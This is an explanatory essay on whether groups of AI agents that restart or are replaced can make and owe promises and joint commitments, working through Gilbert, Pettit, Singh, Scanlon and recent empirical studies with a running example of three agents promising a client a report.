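# Joint commitments and promises by AI collectives whose members restart or are replaced

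## What a joint commitment, a promise and an AI collective are

A promise is an undertaking that one party gives to another, who may then insist that the first party keep it. A joint commitment is a commitment that two or more parties create together and that none of them can cancel alone. It is the central notion in the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of how people act together. Groups of people often make both, as when a firm promises a delivery date or a committee resolves to meet again in March. Groups of AI agents now produce sentences in the form of such promises and resolutions. An AI collective is a set of AI agents working together under shared instructions, roles or records, and each agent in it is a member.

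Unlike a committee member, a member of an AI collective may restart before a promise falls due, with no trace of the conversation in which it was made, or a different model may replace it. It is then unclear whether anyone still owes what was promised, and if so, who.

For example, on Monday three agents, a planner, an analyst and a checker, promise a client an audited report by Friday. They also agree among themselves that nothing goes out unchecked. On Tuesday all three restart. By Thursday their operator, the company that runs them, has replaced the model in each of the three roles. On Friday the client writes to ask where the report is, but none of the agents that receive the message took part in Monday's conversation.

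### Owing something to someone

If the report never comes, the client will be disappointed and may also have a complaint against someone. Such a complaint requires a directed obligation, which is an obligation that one party owes to another in particular, who can demand performance and complain of breach.

Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, uses a promise to help Stephanie move house as an example of a duty owed to a particular person. Whoever makes the promise ought to help and owes that help to Stephanie, so breaking it is wrong and also wrongs her. A duty not to cut down redwoods just for fun, if there is one, can also rule out competing reasons instead of merely outweighing them, but someone who breaks it wrongs nobody in particular.

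Philosophers disagree about what the "to her" adds. Some say it gives Stephanie a special standing to demand the help. Jonker finds this either obscure or inaccurate, since a bystander may also insist that the promisor turn up, and sometimes should, if Stephanie is too timid to do it. On Jonker's own account, the difference shows after a breach, when Stephanie is the proper recipient of apology and redress and has the power to forgive. *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, by Attie-Picker, disputes an inference that most philosophers take for granted, that if "X has an obligation to Y", then "Y has an entitlement against X". The disagreement matters to the client because it affects whether software can owe an obligation. If the party with the obligation need only be something on which one can make demands, software that can receive messages might qualify. If Jonker is right, that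 party presumably must also be able to apologise and make amends. Jonker holds that only persons, "or perhaps groups of persons", can owe or be owed such an obligation.

Obligations that come from promises are voluntary and directed. Nobody has to promise, and the promisor owes performance only to the promisee, whereas everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Promises*, 2008). Theorists attribute the binding force of promises to a power to oblige oneself by speaking, a social convention, the expectations that a promise raises, or joint commitment.

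A promise is easy to confuse with a forecast or a statement of intent, particularly when a language model writes all three in the same helpful tone. On Monday the planner could have written that the report would probably be ready by Friday, that the team meant to finish it by Friday, or that the team gave the client its word. Philip Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, distinguishes such statements by the excuses they leave a speaker who then fails to act. Someone who merely reports an intention, as one might report a stranger's, can say "I was mistaken about my own mind" or "I changed my mind". Avowing the intention rules out the first excuse, and pledging it rules out both. A forecast of one's own conduct is like a mere report in this respect, since it can turn out false without anyone breaking their word.

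A restarted agent seems to have an excuse that Pettit does not list, namely that it has no trace of having made the pledge. Pettit also notes that a pledge is a commitment in the game theorist's sense, in which speakers stake something on their words to make them credible. This explains why a client would rely on a pledge, but it does not yet show that anyone owes the client anything.

Research on multi-agent systems, software in which several autonomous programs interact, drew a similar distinction decades ago. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Munindar Singh recalls separating an agent's "psychological" commitment to its own plans from a "social" commitment that one party has to another. A party can have a social commitment without intending to fulfill it. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane has a commitment to each of the 120 passengers, but it cannot have the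 goal of boarding them all. Social commitments don't require belief either. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the commitment holds whether or not either of them believes in it, and Alessia can file a complaint. This makes the notion attractive for machines whose states of mind are disputed and may not persist.

### The notation

Singh also introduced the usual notation for such commitments. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p), in which x is the debtor, y is the creditor and p is the condition that discharges the commitment. G is the "context group", whose norms apply and which hears disputes, roughly as eBay does for its buyers and sellers. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, then made the conditional form basic, in which x commits to y to bring about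 u if r holds. An unconditional commitment is the case where r is true.

Recent studies of language-model agents have taken over the conditional form. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use four places, for the agent, the creditor, a condition and an action. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, add a time window and a term for release. The four-place version is enough for most purposes:

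C(x, y, φ, α): x owes y the action α once condition φ holds.

The commitment requires nothing of x until the condition φ comes true. Then x must do the action α, which discharges the commitment. If φ comes true and x never does α, x violates the commitment.

Singh treats a commitment that is active in this sense as the counterpart of a directed obligation, with some reservations. In computer science, "commitment" lacks the moral connotation of "obligation", so a correct formula does not settle whether anyone has a moral duty. A commitment also arises only from the debtor's own communications, whereas a designer can simply impose an obligation. An operator's instruction to finish by Friday is therefore not a promise to the client, even if the agents follow it exactly. The promise, if there was one, came from Monday's message to the client.

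With K as a name for the collective, that promise is

C(K, client, true, deliver the audited report by Friday).

The third place holds "true" because the agents attached no condition. The agreement among the three is conditional, and it applies again each time a document is ready:

C(planner, {analyst, checker}, a document is ready to go out, hold it until the checker has passed it),

with a matching line for the analyst and another for the checker. Three lines of this kind treat the agreement as a bundle of individual undertakings. Singh's notation also permits a group to be the creditor of its own members, which would put K in the second place, and Gilbert's theory would make the three debtors jointly, not one by one.

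The client is there all week to be owed the promise, so the only doubt is who, if anyone, still owes it. But the agents on both sides of the internal agreement have stopped running by Thursday. If the first complete draft is ready on Friday morning, φ first becomes true after all of them are gone.

### How agents restart and give way to others

A language model is a large fixed set of numbers used to compute output text from input text. In ordinary use it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent is a model together with software that calls it repeatedly. For each call, the software assembles a text, known as the agent's context, from the operator's instructions, the messages so far and the results of any tools the model has used. The agent appears to remember earlier calls because the software includes text from them in the context.

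Within one conversation, the software resends the whole exchange to the model. Between conversations, something outside the model has to store the information. Tang and colleagues built five versions of an assistant to isolate such differences. One has no tools, and another can write notes in one session and read them in the next. In a third, a scheduler starts the agent when a task comes due; the other four run only when the user writes. In half of the trials, they told the model these facts. For example, they told the version without tools that it could not act between messages and did not remember past conversations. They say that real deployments almost never give the model this information. A model may therefore promise something for Friday without knowing whether it will run then.

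In some of Wei and colleagues' trials, the software appended a short list to every turn, giving the open commitment, the person the agent owed it to, and anyone that person had named to decide in their place. Such a list is a record, meaning anything outside the members that sets down what they undertook. Task lists and message logs can also be records. An agent with such a list can act on a promise from many turns back because the list repeats it every turn, much as a person might act on a note in their own handwriting without remembering writing it.

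Models, instructions and records are thus separate parts, and an operator can change any one of them without changing the others. In a restart, a member keeps the same model but begins again with none of its earlier context. In a replacement, a different model takes the member's place. A restart can lose more information about a promise than a replacement does. If an analyst restarts without any record, the model that joined in the promise has no trace of it. If the operator instead replaces the analyst and gives the new model Monday's full log, that model has the full text of a promise it did not help make. The nearest human parallels are amnesia and staff turnover, though these rarely affect everyone in a firm within a few days.

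Tuesday's effect on the three agents therefore depends on whether anyone recorded Monday's undertakings and whether the software shows that record to the members again. The same is true on Thursday, but even with a perfect record, the new models would only learn that someone had made a promise, and they would not become the ones who made it.

### What can take the place of x

An engineer can easily fill the place of x. Singh treats named groups as agents in their own right so that their membership can change while their identity stays constant. If K is the debtor on Monday, it is still the debtor on Friday, even if its members have changed. This is a sensible way to record debts, and firms record theirs the same way, but it is a modelling decision. Naming three programs, or three passers-by, does not by itself make them something that can owe a client a report.

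Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency is more demanding. In List's version, as summarised in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026), an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. A group agent is a group organised so that it meets these conditions itself. Pettit stresses flexibility. Strangers on a beach who form a chain to save a drowning child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done had the child been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures that determine what it would do in different circumstances, and they keep working when personnel change. A group person also needs a voice, which members can provide by authorising a spokesperson or a procedure whose declarations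 settle what the group believes and intends. The group can then give its word through that voice, and others can hold the group to it. Pettit calls such a group a person in a functional sense borrowed from Hobbes, and leaves moral status aside.

Giving a group a single voice is hard because majority votes can contradict each other, even with only three members. Suppose the audited report is ready if and only if its figures add up and its sources check out. The planner accepts the figures but doubts the sources, the checker accepts the sources but doubts the figures, and the analyst accepts both. By majority vote, the figures are fine, the sources are fine, and the report is not ready. No agent can act on that set of views. Pettit's remedy is to compare each vote with the earlier ones and reopen the matter when they clash, so the group will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

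Whether the planner, the analyst and the checker amount to a group agent thus depends on how the operator has set them up. If they share a task list, a rule for settling disagreements and one channel for addressing clients, they come fairly close to Pettit's company. If they only pass drafts around, they are closer to the people on the beach. But Pettit defines group agency for human beings, who knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. He contrasts them with ants and bees, whose colonies pursue goals through members that have no discretion. It is not obvious whether a language model following a role description is more like the humans or the insects in this respect. An older objection, which Fourie traces to Velasquez, is that collections of people have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because real intentions need a conscious mind. Even if this is true of a company, its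 employees still have real intentions, whereas in an AI collective the same doubt applies to each member.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a test that avoids these questions. It counts a group as a collective agent when treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what the group does. Many AI collectives could pass. But the paper's examples of intuitively unified groups include a school of fish avoiding a predator, and a school of fish cannot make a promise. Predictably pursuing a goal may make a group an agent in a loose sense, but the client needs a group person, or a person or company behind the group.

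A collective that was a group person on Monday must still exist on Friday. Tang and colleagues draw on a standard principle of commitment semantics that an agent cannot directly commit another agent. If Thursday's planner is a different agent from Monday's, then Monday's planner could not bind it simply by giving its own word. Singh's framework includes delegation, which replaces one debtor with another. But in the version taught in Singh (2019), *Service-Oriented Computing*, the original debtor stays ultimately responsible, and Monday's models are no longer there. An operator also does not delegate a promise merely by swapping one model for another. So if the client still has a debtor on Friday, x must stand for something that was there on both days. The models themselves no longer qualify after Thursday, but the role, the record, the collective and the operator are still candidates.

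## How a joint commitment is made and what it creates

Besides promising the client a report, the three agents agreed among themselves on Monday to send nothing unchecked. On Gilbert's theory, that agreement is one joint commitment, rather than three separate ones, only if their exchange met certain conditions.

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, uses joint commitment to explain several features of an example in which two people, José and Marta, are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can demand that he start walking again and rebuke him for stopping, though it is not obvious that a passer-by could do either. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have asked her first. They can be going to the bank together even if both privately hope never to arrive, with Marta planning to pick a quarrel on the way and José planning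 to complain about his knee. The goal they have together is enough to explain why each keeps walking, so neither needs a private wish to get there.

### From a decision to a joint commitment

*Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015) explains the idea by starting with one person's decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then notices her mistake. It is a mistake even if she chose the café on a whim, because she had decided to go there and had not changed her mind. Her decision committed her by an act of her will alone, and she could have cancelled it by herself at any time. In a joint commitment, the wills of two or more people commit those same people "as one".

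In what Gilbert calls the basic case, parties make a joint commitment when each openly expresses to the others a readiness to be committed with them in a particular way. These expressions must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows of them, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, but nothing else is necessary. For example, when Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's", they are jointly committed to dancing together.

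Bob understands that he cannot create the commitment without Lily, but he does not have to say "I'm in if you are". Butterfill's lecture notes *Joint Action* describe a problem with such conditions, raised by the philosopher Abe Roth. If each walker is committed only if the other is, then each one's commitment depends on itself, and it is unclear whether either is committed at all. Gilbert avoids this circularity by having both parties express readiness for a single commitment that they create together.

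The parties always commit to doing something "as a body", which means that their separate words and actions must together imitate a single agent doing it. "Doing" includes believing. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he tells her he is about to prove an important theorem, whatever she privately thinks of him. The three agents would have to act like one careful author who sends out nothing unchecked. Each would then be individually committed to doing its part, and could not drop that commitment while the joint one stood.

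Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed a "plural subject", but she denies that any new centre of consciousness appears. Her theory also requires less of a group than Pettit's account of group agency does. Bob and Lily can be jointly committed to a dance even though they have no procedure for settling what they would do in other circumstances.

With three parties it also matters who was speaking to whom. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026), in *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, imagine Alex inviting Baldo and Carla to a small party. If each pair settles the matter in a private conversation, each pair has a commitment but the three have none as a group. In their logic a point represents one agent's commitments, a line between two points represents a joint commitment of two agents, and a filled triangle represents a joint commitment of three. The private conversations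 produce only the triangle's sides. The formula D_G φ means that the group G is jointly committed to φ, and its truth condition in a configuration X of a model C is

C, X ⊨ D_G φ if and only if G ⊆ χ(X), and C, Y ⊨ φ for every Y such that G ⊆ χ(X ∩ Y).

Here χ(X) is the set of agents that appear in X. The first clause requires every member of G to be in that set. The second requires φ to hold in every configuration where G's members have the same individual commitments as in X. The first clause distinguishes silence from refusal. Carla has committed herself to staying away if she answers that she can't come, but she has no joint commitment either way if she never answers.

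So it matters how the planner made its proposal on Monday. If it wrote to the analyst and the checker separately, and those two agreed with each other in a third exchange, there were three agreements between pairs. If it posted the proposal in a channel that all three read, they could make a single agreement together. If the checker never replied in that channel, it would have neither joined nor declined, and the other two could not treat it as a party to the agreement.

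### What the parties then owe each other

For Gilbert, saying that José owes it to Marta to keep walking is equivalent to saying that Marta has the standing to demand it and to rebuke him if he stops. She explains this standing with Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand something with standing is to demand it as in some sense one's own. Marta has this standing because she helped determine where the two of them ought to be going. Jonker's bystander could also tell José to get moving, but only Marta could add that she had helped choose the bank as their destination.

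A person can have the standing to make a demand without being justified in making it. Marta might do better to ask José gently whether something is wrong.

The need for the others' agreement before leaving, which Gilbert calls the concurrence condition, has the same source. The parties made the commitment together, so by default they can cancel it only together, but they can arrange things differently. Gilbert describes Patty, who runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks along with him on the understanding that they will do so only as long as it suits both. She can stop whenever she likes. Someone who becomes unable to go on will also usually say so without asking for agreement. But on Monday evening, before any of the agents had restarted, the planner could not have exempted an urgent draft from checking unless the analyst and the checker concurred.

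Gilbert insists that these obligations are not moral requirements. People can jointly commit themselves to something wicked. If a lookout walks away from a burglary, the burglar has standing to complain, although the lookout was right to leave and the burglar ought to keep quiet. The obligation exists because the parties made the commitment together, whatever its content. Moral requirements can also arise without a joint commitment. Two strangers who could save a drowning person only by making a plan together may be morally required to make one, but they are not yet jointly committed, because they have not yet imposed anything on themselves by their own wills. The "ought" in a joint commitment is closer to the one Sophia failed to follow on her way to lunch, except that no party can escape it just by changing their mind.

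If Gilbert is right, the obligations of joint commitment cannot be ruled out for a program just because it is not a moral agent, which is a common reason for denying that a program can owe anything. But these obligations still depend on an exercise of will, which may be just as hard to find in a program.

### Commitments made through authority

People can also be committed by decisions in which they had no part. When Jane tells her husband Tom "You decide where we go" and he says "Okay!", Tom's choice will commit them both. In such cases, which Gilbert calls non-basic, the parties have openly expressed readiness to be committed, within certain limits, by some process, such as one member's decisions. Committees and firms could bind absent members in this way. Gilbert also thinks joint commitments can extend to parties who do not know of each other as individuals.

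If the three agents had accepted on Monday morning that the planner would set their procedures, the planner could have introduced the checking rule by itself that afternoon. The rule would have bound the checker even if no software had called the checker since the morning. But the planner's authority would have come from the morning's joint commitment, so it would have covered only procedures and only the agents that had accepted the arrangement. The planner could not have committed the others to a lower price for the client, or bound a model that arrived on Thursday and had not yet accepted the arrangement.

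### Does acting together create obligations?

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that people can share an intention without owing each other anything. *Joint Action* sets out a version of his account in which two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends that they do it because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. People who meet these conditions often do have obligations to each other, but Bratman thinks these come from other things people tend to do when they plan together, such as giving assurances or encouraging others to rely on them.

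Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, argues that in practice the two theories require much the same of people while they are acting together: they should persist through difficulties, adjust to each other and help when help is needed. But any party can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by giving up its own part, whereas a joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to drop it. Bratman's account could explain how the agents worked together on Monday if they had the right intentions, but it would give them nothing that outlasted those intentions.

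Gilbert and Bratman disagree about one of Gilbert's examples, in which Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned secretly decides to go only halfway. They then meet Pam, and Olive tells her that their intention is to reach the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's statement is true, but Bratman thinks the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind.

Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested such cases in three preregistered experiments with 92, 91 and 63 participants recruited online. In the first, one group read a version in which the plan stayed in place. A second group read that Ned and Olive had each secretly decided to turn back early, and a third read that the two had never had a joint plan and just happened to be on the same path. All participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether Olive's statement was accurate and whether the pair had a commitment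 and an obligation to walk to the top. The second experiment replaced "Our intention is to hike" with the more natural "We will walk". The third used a five-set tennis match, which neither player could finish alone, and left out the version with no joint plan.

| Mean rating, 1 to 5 | Plan intact | Both secretly gave up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
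| Hike, pair committed | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Reworded hike, statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Reworded hike, pair committed | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis, statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | – |
| Tennis, pair committed | 3.70 | 2.83 | – |

Gilbert's theory predicts similar ratings in the first two columns. Only the ratings for the tennis players' statement fit this prediction, since the difference between them was not statistically significant. Ratings of obligation did not differ significantly between versions in any of the experiments, so participants saw about as much obligation between strangers on the same path as between hikers with a plan. Michael and Butterfill suggest that "obligation" may have sounded too strong for a casual outing.

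The results count against Gilbert's further claim that people who share an intention understand that they have these obligations. They are weaker evidence about the concurrence condition, because in every story where someone gave up, both parties did, and two people who each secretly want to stop are close to agreeing to stop. Michael and Butterfill accept that Gilbert could still be right that one party cannot withdraw alone.

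An earlier study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, which Michael and Butterfill describe, bears on concurrence more directly. Its participants seemed to think that someone leaving a joint activity is obliged to tell the other person, but not to ask permission. Löhr objected that participants were asked whether one "should" give notice but whether one "has to" ask permission, which is a stronger demand. It is therefore unsettled whether notice is enough. If it is, the planner could have left the checking agreement by posting a message.

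Miller, in a review of Gilbert's book *Joint Commitment*, offers a case of joint action without obligation. John and Mary are strangers in adjacent locked hotel rooms and cannot communicate. A machine in the wall between them will give each a chocolate bar if both insert their keys within five minutes, and it is common knowledge between them that both want one. Both will presumably use their keys, though neither has expressed readiness for anything or owes the other anything. One can reply on Gilbert's behalf that they are not acting together in the relevant sense. Smith takes both Gilbert and Bratman to be explaining partnership, in which people treat each other as more than part of their circumstances. John may be relying on Mary's key much as he would rely on a train timetable. If that reply works, many AI systems are not acting together either. Agents that only pick up each other's output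 files would be in John and Mary's position, even if the work went smoothly.

Miller also doubts that two expressions of readiness can amount to a commitment, since telling someone you are ready to commit yourself is not yet committing yourself. Butterfill similarly points out that lifting a table takes more than everyone saying they are ready to lift it. Smith answers that a joint commitment is like the state of having promised. It consists in a past undertaking that nobody has yet fulfilled or cancelled, and it influences conduct only through people's beliefs and memories about it. Nobody objects that the state of having promised must involve something more. This helps Gilbert less than it might, because she explains promises themselves by joint commitment, so someone who finds one mysterious will probably find the other mysterious too.

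### Norms that nobody agreed to

Laura Valentini objects to Gilbert's account of social norms, such as queuing, which Gilbert also explains by joint commitment. Stahl (2024) sets out the objection in *Social Norms and Obligation*. If Valentini jumped a queue and someone accused her of violating their joint commitment, she would not know what commitment they meant. Visitors to a foreign country often ought to follow local norms they had no part in making. Valentini also doubts that having joined a community's commitment adds any moral obligation to follow its norms. In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, she proposes instead that people owe each other "agency respect", the respect due to them in light of how they exercise their agency. Norms that rest on people's commitments are therefore morally binding on others, so long as the norms do not conflict with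 morality.

Stahl agrees that outsiders should respect other people's norms, but he thinks Valentini's account leaves out what is special about sharing one. He imagines that he is firmly committed to never wearing a tie and is invited to speak at another university. If he learned that several people there each happened to believe that speakers should wear one, he would have little reason to give in. But if his host told him that the department had a shared norm about ties, he would have at least a weak obligation to comply. In a family whose members call each other on birthdays, any relative has standing to complain when someone forgets, but a stranger who cares just as strongly about birthday calls does not.

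Stahl blames the weakness of Gilbert's theory on the readiness step, since nobody at a bus stop announces a readiness to queue. He therefore removes that step. In his version, a group is jointly committed to a norm if every member meets three conditions. First, the member believes that the norm ought to be followed, though this belief may depend on the others sharing it. Second, it firmly intends the norm to serve as a standard. Third, it accepts criticism from other members who speak as representatives of the group, and considers itself entitled to criticise them in the same way.

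Valentini accepts that some norms rest on joint commitments, and Monday's agreement was explicit, so her queue example does not count against treating it as one. But on her positive account the agents' rule has little moral force of its own, because agency respect is owed to persons. Unless the agents are persons, anyone who ignored their rule would at most fail to respect the people who rely on it. For Gilbert, the important evidence about the agents is what happened in Monday's exchange, while for Stahl it would be how they regard the rule now, including whether the planner accepts the checker's objections as made on behalf of all three. Agents that had never discussed checking could meet Stahl's conditions, if they can have the beliefs and intentions he requires.

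### Testing Monday's exchange

Suppose the planner proposed the rule in the shared channel, and the analyst and the checker each replied "agreed". This exchange has the same form as Bob and Lily's. But Gilbert describes making a joint commitment as a broadly psychological process, and it is uncertain whether the replies expressed any readiness to be jointly committed.

They need not have expressed a wish to have documents checked, since José and Marta can be committed to a walk that neither wants to finish. An insincere agreement may also create a commitment. Singh's commitments hold whether or not the speaker believes in them, and a person who said "Yes! Let's" with no intention of dancing could hardly answer Lily's complaint by saying he never meant it. But such a person knows what he is leading her to think, whereas a language model might produce "agreed" only because the word commonly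 follows a proposal. The message would then be more like an automatic email reply promising an answer soon, which commits the owner of the mailbox, if anyone, and not the mail program.

Whether the word expresses more than this depends partly on what it takes to have an attitude. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two approaches. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists also look for internal states that play the right part in producing the behaviour. Researchers from both camps have argued that language models have something like beliefs and desires, and one has argued the same for intentions.

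On the first approach, one can test the analyst's "agreed" by looking at whether it affects what the analyst does later. If the analyst holds back a document without a reminder, and objects when the planner sends one out unchecked, it makes sense to say that the analyst was ready to be committed. If it would have behaved the same way without the exchange, the word probably expressed nothing. The same behaviour would be weaker evidence if the operator's instructions already required it. Someone who thinks a will requires consciousness will not accept this test, but Gilbert does not state that requirement when she sets out her conditions.

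Two agents can have the same information without either knowing that the other has it, so copies of one model that read the same text don't automatically have common knowledge of it. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) studied this with a game in which a player describes a picture so that some of the other players, but not all, will recognise it. In one setting, two copies of a model received the same set of stories, and each was told which other player had them. The stronger models could then use the stories to give clues that their partner was more likely to understand. In another setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 played in the same games with the same stories. When told that they shared the stories, the models showed awareness of this in their reasoning 96% and 91% of the time. Without being told, they did so 5% and 10% of the time, although they could remember the last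 three rounds.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may draw the inference more often. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) still found a similar weakness when models had to agree on an answer by reasoning about what each of them knew. They did best when their knowledge was symmetric. When it was asymmetric, most models' success rates fell to around 20 to 30%, though one model coordinated nearly every time in both conditions. Even agents with that skill would still need to be told who can see what. An operator can do this by giving all three the same channel and stating in each agent's context that the other two also read it. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims for "approximate" common knowledge among language-model agents and proposes to study it through conversation and updates to the agents' beliefs. People probably manage only an approximation too, so this condition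 need not prevent Monday's agreement. A log that all three receive, without knowing that the others receive it, would not satisfy the condition.

### Three parties or one?

If all three agents ran on the same model on Monday, the agreement may not have had three parties. A joint commitment needs at least two. If the planner, the analyst and the checker were one agent, then that agent was talking to itself and made a decision of its own. It could change its mind as freely as Sophia could, and no other agent would have the standing to complain.

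Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for what counts as one mind in a language model. If the mind is the model itself, an abstract function defined by its structure and numerical parameters, the three agents are one. If it is a "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation, they are three, provided each has its own context. Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance one of the strongest candidates, because what the model computes about earlier parts of a conversation feeds into its later processing. They also defend two views based on personas, the characters that models adopt. On one of these views, copies with the same persona could perhaps count as one mind.

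Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, approach the problem from the law, which has to sanction the agent that did wrong. They count agents by coherent bundles of beliefs and goals. In their example, an outsider always blames Anna for what her identical twin Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, blaming Anna will not deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. If each is content so long as either of them gets her way, the law should treat them as one and punish both. Arbel and colleagues admit that the test is hard to apply to a swarm of copies, such as the one created when an assistant starts seventeen more of itself to fix a slow internet connection.

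If the planner wants the report out quickly and the checker wants no errors in it, they are plausibly two parties by this way of counting, and the checker has a reason to want the planner bound. If all three agents want exactly the same thing, they are closer to being one agent, and their agreement makes less difference. Copies of one model can be in either situation, depending on their instructions and what each has seen.

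A model's opinion about whether another deployment is itself is poor evidence of how many agents there are, because a modest amount of training can reverse it. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. Hao and Ho then trained versions of the models on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Versions trained to identify with their parameters said yes 70% of the time, those trained to identify with their goal 80%, and those trained to identify with their preferences 83%. Versions trained to identify with a single running process never said yes. A model's opinion may still matter to Gilbert's first condition, because a model that takes the checker to be itself may not be ready to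 be committed with someone else.

Such beliefs can also change how models treat each other. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had older models play a game in which players contribute to a common pool. In their first study, models instructed to put collective welfare first contributed less when told, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. The differences were mostly much smaller when the researchers reworded the instructions, so it is unwise to assume that copies will either trust or distrust each other.

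This affects only what the agents could owe one another, not the promise to the client, who is plainly a separate party.

### An agreement and an operator's rule

The operator could instead have required the same checking by including the line "nothing goes out unchecked" in its instructions to all three agents. That rule would apply before any of them wrote anything. It would be imposed from outside, like the requirement on the two strangers who could save a drowning person, and a reply of "agreed" would only acknowledge it. The operator could withdraw it without asking any of the agents. If the planner skipped the check, the checker could report the breach, but it could not complain as one of those who had made the rule.

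The operator's rule does not qualify as a joint commitment under Gilbert's non-basic cases either. Tom can commit Jane because she told him to decide, and an employee similarly accepts an employer's authority by signing a contract. An agent, however, usually starts work with the operator's authority already written into its context. The operator's decisions could jointly commit the agents only if they had first accepted that authority together, and being built to follow instructions is not the same as accepting it.

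An operator could also tell the agents to agree on quality rules of their own, which would not necessarily prevent a joint commitment. Smith notes that people can enter joint commitments reluctantly, for lack of a better option, and colleagues whose manager tells them to work out a rota can still hold each other to it. But the agents would need some part in settling the rule. If the instructions dictated both the rule and the agents' replies, the matching statements in the log would come only from the operator.

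A rule and an agreement can require the same thing, as when two drivers whom the law already forbids to speed also agree with each other not to. One can then end while the other stays in force. If the operator had told the planner on Monday evening to skip the check for an urgent draft, the operator would have lifted its own rule. But if the planner, the analyst and the checker had made a joint commitment that afternoon, the analyst and the checker could each still have complained, because they would not have concurred in the change.

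## What makes a promise binding

The client took no part in the agents' agreement about checking. It has only Monday's message, in which the planner wrote that the team would deliver the audited report by Friday. Most people would say that this message created an obligation as soon as the client accepted it. David Hume found it baffling that uttering words with a certain intention could do this, and in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compares the supposed effect to transubstantiation. Philosophers have since offered several explanations, and they disagree about what the planner had to do on Monday for the client to be owed anything.

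The word "promise" also has a weaker sense in engineering. In promise theory, which *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies to people and machines working together, a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that creates no obligation. A contract is an agreement made up of many such promises in both directions. A log entry labelled "promise" in such a system might record only an intention, in which case the explanations below would not apply to it.

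### Practices and expectations

Hume thought a promise means nothing unless people already have a convention of making and keeping promises. In his account, everyone can see that they gain from the convention, so self-interest gives each person a reason to keep their word as long as others do. Moral feeling later adds a second reason, with some help from education and politicians.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), based the duty to keep promises on fairness. Promises exist only because of a rule, just as home runs exist only because of the rules of baseball. The rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X, unless they have an accepted excuse. If the practice of promising is just and someone has willingly taken its benefits, fairness requires them to follow the rule rather than free ride on other people's honesty.

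If a promise binds because the promisor has benefited from the practice of promising, the operator's obligation is easier to explain than the planner's. The operator wins clients because they can rely on what it tells them, but it is hard to say what the planner has gained from the practice. Hume's appeal to self-interest also works best for a promisor that lasts long enough to need other people's trust.

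T. M. Scanlon's objection, the best known, is that such theories identify the wrong victim. If the report never comes, that should mainly wrong the client, not everyone who relies on the practice of promising. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace suggest combining two explanations, in which the practice explains the obligation and the client's expectations explain why a breach wrongs the client in particular. Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* describes another of Scanlon's cases, which is harder to deal with in this way. Two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon, and manage to promise each other an exchange. They seem to owe each other the weapons, although they share no practice of promising.

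Scanlon derives promissory obligation from a duty not to manipulate people unfairly. Suppose that A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be assured of this. A aims to give that assurance and has good reason to think it has succeeded. B knows all this, and each knows that the other knows. Under Scanlon's Principle F, A must then do the thing unless B consents to its not being done or A has some special justification. Judith Jarvis Thomson also requires that the promisee relied on the promise and lost by it. A client who filed Monday's message and made no plans around it could have a complaint on Scanlon's view but not on hers.

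Some of these conditions concern only the client, who can expect a report no matter what kind of thing the planner is. The others require the planner to know what the client wants and to aim to reassure the client, which raises the same doubts about a language model's attitudes as the reply "agreed" did.

Critics say that Scanlon's theory is circular. The client would naturally say that it expects the report because the planner promised it and so has to deliver. But on Scanlon's view the planner does not have to deliver until the client expects delivery, so the client cannot use the obligation as its reason for expecting delivery. Abraham Roth replies that the promisee accepts a promise by intending that the promisor perform. Someone who intends to take a walk believes they will take it without needing further evidence, and Roth thinks the promisee's belief can be reasonable in the same way.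 The reply is ingenious, though it is odd to think of the client as intending the planner's work.

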